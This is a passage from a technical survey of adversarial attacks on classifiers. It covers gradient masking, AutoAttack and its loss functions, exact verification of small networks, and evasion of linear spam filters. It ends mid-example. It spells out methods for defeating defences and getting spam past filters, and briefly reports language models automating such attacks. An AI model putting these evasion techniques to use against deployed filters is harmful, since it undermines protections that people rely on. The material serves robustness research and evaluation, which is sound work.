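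If an attack uses only the signs of the gradient, a tiny gradient hurts it only through rounding. An entry that rounds to zero has no sign to follow, and one near the limit of the computer's precision may have the wrong sign.

To demonstrate the effect, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images against a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing any of the model's decisions. In the main evaluation, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the model's accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images, whereas the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had published 43.17%, so they had evidently avoided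 most of the problem in their own evaluation.

Carlini and Wagner's objective avoids the vanishing multipliers by taking the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, however, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein divide by another difference of logits to cancel the scale. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

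−(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The table compares the three objectives for a classifier with three classes, of which the first is correct.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Carlini and Wagner's objective | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 | 0 after rounding | −2,000 | −0.5 |
| 4, 3.5, 1 | 0.505 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 3, 4, 1 (misclassified) | 1.349 | 1 | 0.33 |

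The DLR loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong, and it doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. In Croce and Hein's comparison, Carlini and Wagner's objective was at most 5 points better than the DLR loss on any model and up to 21 points worse.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at nine wrong classes, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class. Targeting each class makes the search try directions it might otherwise have missed, and on one model this lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

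Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the two largest. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that 100 steps with this loss give results comparable to 4,900 steps of AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

Overconfidence is one cause of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking. They then found ways around those defences, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

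Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, where the output stays constant over a stretch and then jumps. The attacker can run the real operation when computing the network's output, then replace it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Other defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so the gradient varies between runs and a single sample may point the wrong way. Attackers can correct for this by averaging many samples. Croce and Hein tested six randomised models. Against three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at every step, and one model's accuracy under attack fell from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. Randomness had little influence in the other three, so they attacked those without averaging, and one fell from 47.6%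 to 9.92%. Seven of the nine results were more than 10 points below the published figure.

A common sign of gradient masking is that an attack that ignores the gradient succeeds more often than one that uses it. The gradient gives the attacker extra information, so this should not happen if the gradient is useful. A clear example is the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, whose layers keep only their k largest values, so the output can jump whenever a value enters or leaves the top k. The published robust accuracy was 52.4%. The best gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced it to 32.34%, but a random search reduced it to 20.44%.

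### Random search over squares

The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, is a random search that needs only the model's output scores. The attacker repeatedly picks a random square patch of the image, changes its pixels within the allowed bound, and keeps the change only if it improves the attack objective.

The Square Attack is a local search on continuous features, because each candidate differs from the current image only inside one patch. It doesn't use gradients, so it can jump across a flat region of the loss. Its L-infinity form moves pixels to the ends of their permitted range, so in the one-pixel example from the previous section it would try −1 almost immediately and keep that value because the loss there is 1.2.

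The Square Attack needs many trials. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 evaluations of the model per image, compared with 100 steps for each run of Auto-PGD. Even with more evaluations, it finds fewer adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on networks with informative gradients.

The fourth attack in the set, FAB, solves the other form of the problem by looking for the smallest change that causes an error. It approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the percentage of test images that each of five models still classifies correctly. The models include one from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), by Wang and Zhang, and one by Pang and colleagues (2020).

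| Model | No attack | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
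| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

No single attack is dependable. FAB found no adversarial examples against the k-winners-take-all network, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy on a model that the DLR loss broke completely. Random search can also miss gradient masking. On Wang and Zhang's model it did worse than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and only the attacks with other objectives exposed the masking. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four and stayed within 12 percentage points of the best attack on every model.

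The Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on most MNIST models. Its strength against Mądry and colleagues' network is consistent with the pixel thresholds in that network's first layer.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines gradients and local search in attacks that may change only a few pixels, such as 20 in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker uses the gradient to propose a change and the loss to decide whether to accept it. Across the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, this method broke 455 images that sAA, the rival attack, had missed, while sAA broke 263 that the new method had missed. Testing with either attack alone therefore overestimated robust accuracy.

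### Ordinary networks mislead attackers too

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured three sources of overestimated robustness in conventionally trained, undefended networks. They gave the standard attacks as many random starts as the corrected attacks had evaluations, so that extra attempts would not explain the difference in results.

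Gradient attacks can be weakened by a loss so close to zero that its gradient is unreliable. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected this by computing the loss for the second most likely class instead of the correct one, which makes the loss large again. With this change, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales intermediate values) fell from 28.66% to 9.93% under the fast gradient sign method and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. The problem was worse in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because large weights inflate the logits.

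Kinks in standard components also made gradients misleading. A ReLU passes a gradient only if its input is positive, and max pooling passes one only to the largest value in each group. A change to the image can switch these units, so the gradient at the starting point no longer describes the network at the end of the step. In one small network, one step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan used BPDA to replace both components with smooth versions in the gradient computation. This usually changed the results by about a percentage point, but on a larger network trained to read house numbers, accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. PGD was less affected because each of its steps is shorter.

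The last source of apparent robustness was too few attack steps. A network trained with excessive weight decay had 7.11% accuracy under five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network without it. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy was also below 0.1%. A five-step test alone might have made weight decay look like a weak defence. Starting PGD where the gradient changes quickly found more adversarial examples with the same computation, reducing the 7.11% accuracy to 3.60%.

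These errors distort the one-step attack most. They weaken PGD by a few points at most in Lee and Chandrakasan's main comparison, but that can reverse the ranking of two network designs. In some applications, rounding still makes the attack fail completely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers that read ballot marks and often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The researchers traced these zeros to limited numerical precision and overcame them with a modified DLR loss. They modified it because the original needs a third-highest logit, which a two-class classifier does not have.

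### Where the leaders stand

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard scored 65.87% with changes of up to 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 29th with 44.04%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard again and found 98 models in the same category, none newer than 2024. The most robust, a very large network named MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The attacks fool it on about 18% of all images, in addition to the 6.4% it misclassifies without an attack. On average, models in the category classified 53.44% of images correctly under attack.

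Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered images. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between robust models and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks made for one defence

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed attack. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies how the defence works and designs an attack for it. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, describes such evaluations as valuable but slow and impossible to standardise. The leaderboard therefore restricts which models it accepts and tests them with AutoAttack. The paper also invites outsiders to submit adaptive results so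 that defences do not become over-adapted to AutoAttack.

The dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues broke in 2026 is an example of such over-adaptation. It doubles the number of outputs by giving each class a dummy, so "cat" is paired with "dummy cat". Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat". If the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, a conventional attack, which only needs to raise some other output above cat, may end with logits of 4, 5 and 3, because dummy cat is the closest. The defence still reports "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker must raise dog above both cat and dummy cat.

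Here an attack can fail even when its gradient is exact, because it is optimizing the wrong objective, so better numerical precision would not help. Yu and colleagues used an objective that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together and adjusts the balance between them during the search. Their attack reduced robust accuracy to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, had an accuracy of 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under white-box PGD. A black-box version of PGD reduced accuracy to 48.76%, which is again a warning sign of gradient masking. BPDA, using a neural network as the smooth stand-in for the compressor, then reduced it to 0.98%. Compressors that produce more realistic images lost little accuracy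 under the same adaptive attacks. With larger changes of up to 16/255, however, the stand-in sometimes worked better than the true gradient even on these compressors, so they may also mask gradients to some extent.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all with adaptive attacks. Such attacks have been laborious because each defence must be studied individually, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured whether language models could do this work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, reduced the accuracy of one defence from 84.6% to 0.6%, but several other defences withstood every model tested. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their failures are a poor guide to what automated attacks can do now.

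### The reinforcement-learning claim

In June 2026 *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* proposed training image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network guesses a class, partly at random, and receives a reward if the guess is right, whereas in ordinary training it learns directly from the correct label. The researchers compared the two methods on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, using 250 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 7. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under attack from 5.00% to 55.77% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about 2 points.

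They attribute the difference to how the gradient behaves during the attack. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and −1 opposite ones). On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was low and sometimes about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other.

The size of the L2 limit is a reason for doubt. A limit of 7 lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values by 32/255 each, four times the usual bound. As the researchers raised the limit from 0.25 to 7, the network's accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.98% to 55.77%, a surprisingly small drop if the attack was working. PGD also did poorly against the ordinary network, which kept 53.86% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. RobustBench lists 0.00% at that limit for a different network with ordinary training.

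The researchers' own further tests removed nearly all of the advantage.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The most telling test used adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network with the same L2 limit of 7. The reinforcement-trained network classified only 8.29% of them correctly. At least nine in ten images therefore either had an adversarial example within that limit or were already misclassified, even though the network had classified 55.77% correctly under PGD. The paper concludes that this training makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but does not remove them. It still counts this as a practical benefit, because many evaluations rely on PGD. The benefit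 is slight against an attacker who can download AutoAttack or train an ordinary network. Reinforcement learning also took about 300 minutes of training, compared with 20 for the ordinary method.

A network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training held up better. It kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone, and 32.41% under the Square Attack, compared with 19.55%. The Square Attack does not use gradients, so gradient masking would not easily explain the advantage there. But the adversarial training in both networks was weak, with single steps of 3/255, and the combined network remains well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger one. The researchers leave testing an attack designed specifically for reinforcement-trained networks to future work.

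## Small networks solved exactly, and what gradient attacks missed

A stronger attack can show that PGD overestimated a network's robustness, but not how many adversarial examples the stronger attack itself missed. On a small enough network, an exact solver can determine whether an adversarial example exists for each test image, so researchers can count how often PGD missed one.

### Why exact answers are expensive

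A ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Among images that produce the same state in every unit, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels. Searching those images for an adversarial example is therefore a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently. But each unit whose state is undecided can double the number of linear programs, so ten undecided units give up to 1,024 and 121 can give more than 10³⁶.

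The doubling shows only that trying every case is slow, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem itself is NP-complete. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) relies on this result. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

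The hardness arises because ReLU units can express logical conditions. Let p, q and r be inputs between 0 and 1. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Writing 1 − p in place of p expresses "not p". A network can add up m such conditions. For each of its n inputs it can also add |p − 0.5|, which takes two ReLU units and reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if p is exactly 0 or 1. The total can therefore reach m + n/2 only if some choice of zeros and ones meets every condition. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, the classic NP-complete problem.

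### One switch for each unit

Tjeng and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the input of a ReLU unit and h its output, and suppose z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero) as the image varies within the ball. The encoding adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

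h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u · a leave only h = 0. If a is 1, h ≥ z and the last inequality leave only h = z. Other constraints keep each pixel in its permitted range and make some wrong class score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the network is robust on that image.

For example, a unit might have input z = 2p − q − 0.3, where pixels p and q both have an original brightness of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, z ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so the unit can be on or off and needs a switch. With ε = 0.05, z ranges from 0.05 to 0.35, so the unit is always on and the solver can use h = z. A smaller ball therefore usually makes the exact problem easier.

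The solver begins by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, but it also allows outputs that the units can't actually produce. For instance, when the input of the example unit is 0 and ε = 0.1, the relaxed inequalities allow an output of up to 0.083. If even this looser problem has no solution, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, solves both versions, and keeps splitting any version it can't yet settle. This method is called branch and bound.

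Good bounds greatly reduce the running time. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough ranges for each unit, as in the example, and solve linear programs for tighter ones only where the rough range leaves the unit undecided. They tested this at ε = 0.1 on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, of which about 121 per image were undecided. On average, the solver explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree per image, far below the worst case, and took 3.5 seconds. When they replaced the separate limits l and u with one symmetric limit, the average time rose to 4,598 seconds.

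Training affects solving time, as does network size. A network of the same design trained against PGD had about 546 undecided units per image and took 136 seconds on average. Carlini and colleagues, using a different solver, found their PGD-trained network easier to analyse than an ordinary one and could not explain why.

### How many errors PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues examined four networks of that 4,804-unit design, each for a different value of ε. They took the one for ε = 0.1 from earlier work by Kolter and Wong and trained the other three with the same method, which minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. The solver finished on all 10,000 MNIST test images for each network, so the networks' true error rates under attack are known.

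| ε | Error without an attack | Error found by PGD | True error | Share of added errors found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any attack. At ε = 0.1, attacks can add 2.49 percentage points of error, and PGD found 2.22 of them, missing 27 images. At ε = 0.4, it found 13.09 of 22.85 points and missed 976 images. Using PGD alone, the estimated robust accuracy of that network would have been 60.78%, while the true value was 51.02%.

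PGD never succeeded on an image where the solver failed to find an adversarial example. On a PGD-trained network of 400 units, where the solver also decided every image at ε = 0.1, PGD found 88% of the added errors. The solver left a few images undecided on two CIFAR-10 networks, so the share PGD found is known only as a range. It was between 82% and 85% on the smaller network, with changes of up to 2/255, and between 77% and 82% on the larger one, with changes of up to 8/255.

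The 57% figure can't be assumed to hold for PGD in general. Tjeng and colleagues do not report the attack's step count or step size for this comparison, and their analysis of the misses used a single random start per image. More restarts, or the attack objectives that Croce and Hein later introduced, might well have found more adversarial examples. Each row of the table also describes a different network, so differences between rows may not be due to ε alone.

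A second comparison suggests that PGD need not miss so many errors when ε is large. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the same solver on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in a similar way for the same four bounds. PGD found 90%, 88%, 88% and 91% of the added errors. However, the network trained for ε = 0.4 misclassified 68% of the test images before any attack, so it is hardly a useful classifier.

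### Why the misses lie near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD was very successful when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

They explain this through basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which the search reaches it. The probability that a single random start succeeds is the share of the ball that these basins cover. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, adversarial examples probably fill a good part of the ball and many starting points lead to them, but if it lies just inside the edge, they probably fill very little of it.

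Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1, and the classifier errs only when both pixels have brightened by more than some threshold. The adversarial examples then fill one corner of the square of permitted changes. The corner takes up one sixteenth of the square if the threshold is 0.05, and one four-hundredth if it is 0.09. PGD can reach the corner from outside it, but is likely to do so from fewer starting points when the corner is smaller.

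For images with equally distant adversarial examples, PGD also succeeded less often against the networks trained for a larger ε, at least when that distance was well below both training bounds. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the permitted bound, and PGD would then make it look robust.

### How far attacks are from the smallest change

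Carlini and colleagues measured how much a heuristic attack overestimates the smallest adversarial distance, instead of how many images it misses. They chose ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, first with Carlini and Wagner's attack and then with Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact solver. Binary search with Reluplex gave them the smallest possible distance to within 0.001.

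Both networks had to be tiny, with 24 units in each layer and fewer than 100 hidden units in total. One had ordinary training and reached 97% accuracy, and the other had PGD training. Even at this size, many of the 90 searches in each setting ran out of time.

| Training and distance measure | Searches finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
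| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| PGD, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the L1 result for the ordinary network because only six searches finished. They conclude that iterative attacks come close to the optimum, and they see this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack.

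On the ordinary network, the attack's L-infinity distance averaged 0.042 over the 38 finished searches but 0.063 over all 90, so the solver mostly finished where adversarial examples were nearby. The gaps for the remaining 52 searches could be larger or smaller, so the average gap for the finished searches may not hold for all 90.

The 12% figure is an average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For a picture of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially led away from the closest adversarial example, and the search settled in a worse local optimum.

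Carlini and colleagues confirmed this by moving the original image slightly towards the known minimum before starting gradient descent, which then reached it. Random steps before the descent did not help much, so random restarts may be a poor remedy when only a few directions lead to the best answer. An attack that did poorly on an image for one target often did poorly on it for others, so ninety searches on ten images are weaker evidence than ninety independent ones.

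An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example makes an image wrongly count as robust only when the true distance is just under the bound ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the attack overshoots the minimum distance by 12%. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.05, the attack finds one at 0.056, well within the bound. If the nearest is at 0.09, the attack finds one at 0.101, just outside the bound, and the image is counted as robust.

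The solver also gave better evidence for adversarial training than any attack could. In the 35 searches that finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these minimums are exact, no future attack can undo this gain on those images. In seven of the 35 searches, however, the minimum distance shrank, by 12.8% on average.

### When the solver runs out of time

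Salman and colleagues gave an exact solver an hour per image on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and it could still fail on an ordinary network with just two hidden layers of 100 units.

| ε | Error found by PGD | Error found by the solver | Highest error still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% |
| 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% |
| 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% | 94.04% |

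At ε = 0.05, the solver found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but it could not determine whether one existed for about 41% of the test images. PGD may therefore have found nearly all of the errors added by perturbation, or only about half. This uncertainty grows with ε, as expected if larger balls leave more units undecided.

Faster verifiers avoid branching by keeping a relaxed version of each unit, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust image. Salman and colleagues tested whether better relaxations could close the gap. Their experiments used more than 22 processor-years and included the tightest possible relaxation that treats each layer separately. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the largest ε this method could certify was still 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which PGD had found an adversarial example.

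A gap between the error an attack finds and the bound a verifier proves can come from weakness in either method. On the network that Salman and colleagues solved exactly at ε = 0.1, the true error was 14.45%. PGD found 13.39%, which was closer than the relaxation's upper bound of 17.24%. On the network trained for ε = 0.2, the true error was 36.33%, and the relaxation's bound of 37.50% was closer than the 33.85% that PGD found.

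### What verifiers can take on in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. The leading ones combine fast relaxations on graphics processors with branch and bound, so they split cases only where the relaxation is too loose. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on common tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of tasks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools on 30 sets totaling 3,618 tasks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

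A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. This discourages guessing, but a tool's rank does not measure how large a network it can verify.

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because changing one pixel can leave the states of most units settled. Two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The image transformers, which use the same type of architecture as modern language models, have only about 70,000, and their designers made them shallow and narrow. These transformers classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their tasks allow changes of only 1/255, an eighth of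 the usual bound on RobustBench.

The transformer tasks exclude every image that a simple verifier could easily prove robust and every image on which PGD succeeded, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Any adversarial example that a verifier finds among the remaining images is therefore one that a very thorough PGD attack missed. The proportion of remaining images with such examples would not measure PGD's overall failure rate, because the selection had already removed all of PGD's successes.

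Several verifiers run a gradient attack before attempting a proof, because the attack can settle vulnerable cases with little computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth of 13, tries PGD, then two relaxations, and stops if none of these settles the case.

Proofs have a practical limit because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while computers round every result. An image very close to the decision boundary may therefore be classified differently on different hardware. For this reason, the 2026 rules required every claimed adversarial example to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the example could not overturn another tool's proof.

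### Gradient search on networks too large to solve

For large networks, researchers can often compare heuristics only with one another. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, searched for the input that maximizes a ReLU network's output, with each input value limited to a range. An attacker faces the same problem with a different objective. They tested 720 networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers, and 100 to 10,000 units per layer, and gave each method two hours per network.

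They compared projected gradient methods with SimplexWalk, a local search that uses the network's linear pieces. SimplexWalk solves a linear program to find the best point in the current piece, steps just across the border, and repeats. Each move helps more than a gradient step but takes much longer. SimplexWalk did best on the shallowest and narrowest networks, and it improved with more time. The gradient methods generally won on larger networks.

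Projected gradient ascent did better when it restarted from a randomly altered copy of the best point so far whenever progress stalled. Tong and colleagues think the plain version got trapped in local optima. Carlini and colleagues had found little benefit from random steps, but they took them from the original image rather than repeatedly from the best point so far. A further version also lengthens steps that are too short compared with the distance to the next linear piece. It did best on the deeper networks, where gradients tend to be small.

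This experiment used untrained networks with random weights. Tong and colleagues consider these more representative than a few trained examples, but they are quite unlike an adversarially trained classifier. The team also did not run an exact solver, relying instead on earlier work in which SimplexWalk had scaled better than an exact solver. Their results rank the heuristics but do not show how far the best one was from the global optimum.

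## Word features in spam and text filters: local search by single changes

A spam filter often records only whether each word occurs in an email, so an attacker searches for a set of words to add or remove. Some of these filters are simple enough that one can prove how far a local search can end up from the global optimum. Tong and colleagues' comparison of heuristics on large networks could not provide such a proof.

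### What a spammer can learn from test emails

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers a linear spam filter, which adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but has one spam email that the filter blocks, one legitimate email that it lets through, and a test account to which they can send any mixture of words. Each test shows only whether the email arrived. Every departure from the ideal sales pitch makes the email less useful to the attacker, who wants to find the most useful email that gets through, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

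If the features were continuous, the attacker could get as close to the minimum cost as they liked. As with a limit on the total change, the best attack would then change only one feature, in this case the one with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can estimate the weights by changing one feature at a time and noting where the filter's classification changes.

A word is either in an email or not, so an attacker can't vary it gradually. To learn whether a word raises or lowers the filter's score, the attacker needs two emails that differ only in that word and that the filter classifies differently. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, and they prove that deciding whether one exists for a given word is NP-complete.

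Their proof turns a known hard problem, subset sum, into a spam filter. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Each number becomes the weight of a word, the target becomes the threshold, and one extra word has a weight of 0.5. If all the numbers are whole, adding the extra word can get an email blocked only when the weights of its other words add up to exactly the threshold. With weights of 3, 5, 8 and 13, this can happen at a threshold of 16, because 3 + 13 = 16, but not at 15, because no combination adds up to 15. The 16 combinations of these four words are easy to check, but each additional word doubles the number.

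This result concerns learning the filter, and attacking a known filter can still be easy. If an attacker knows every weight and all changes count equally, they can make the most helpful change first, then the next most helpful, until the email gets through. Lowd and Meek used this method to calculate the true minimum number of changes in their experiments.

### A search that pays at most double

An attacker who doesn't know the filter's weights can still get spam through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally. Lowd and Meek's search starts from the legitimate email, which gets through but differs from the spam in many words. It undoes each difference in turn and keeps the result if the email still gets through. Then it tries to replace each pair of remaining differences with a single new one. It repeats both passes until neither reduces the number of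 differences.

The proof is short. Suppose the spam's score must fall by G points and the cheapest evasion makes m changes, so at least one of them removes G/m points or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at an email with more than 2m changes. If every pair of those changes removed more than G/m points, then m pairs would remove more than G, and the search could have undone a change left over. Some pair must therefore remove G/m points or less. The search could have replaced that pair with the best change from the cheapest evasion, so it cannot have stopped there. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two emails share.)

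The search can still end with more changes than it needs. Suppose the score must fall by 10 points for the email to get through, and the search has made three changes that remove 4 points each. Two other changes that remove 5 points each would be enough. But undoing one of the three leaves a drop of only 8, and replacing two of them with one 5-point change leaves a drop of only 9. Neither move gets the email through, so the search stops at three changes.

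Lowd and Meek tested the search on two linear filters, one with weights set by naive Bayes and the other by maximum entropy. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could change only the words on one of three lists. The first list had 23,000 dictionary words, the second had the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, and the third had 1,000 random English words. The researchers ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list.

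| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
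| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result in every row used 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the proven limit of 2 times. The maximum-entropy filter took fewer changes to evade because it had more large weights.

The table excludes runs in which the search could not start because swapping words between the bodies of the two emails never produced a sign witness. These made up 16.3% of the runs on naive Bayes and 27.6% of those on maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could solve this problem by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. The number of tests is a more serious obstacle, although they think knowledge of how spam filters work could reduce it considerably.

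### Unequal costs make a knapsack problem

Removing a product's name damages a sales pitch more than removing most other words. When changes do different amounts of damage, finding the least damaging set that evades the filter is hard even for an attacker who knows every weight in the filter. This is a version of the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem that asks for the best set of indivisible items when each has its own value and size.

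Suppose the score must fall by 10 points and three changes are available.

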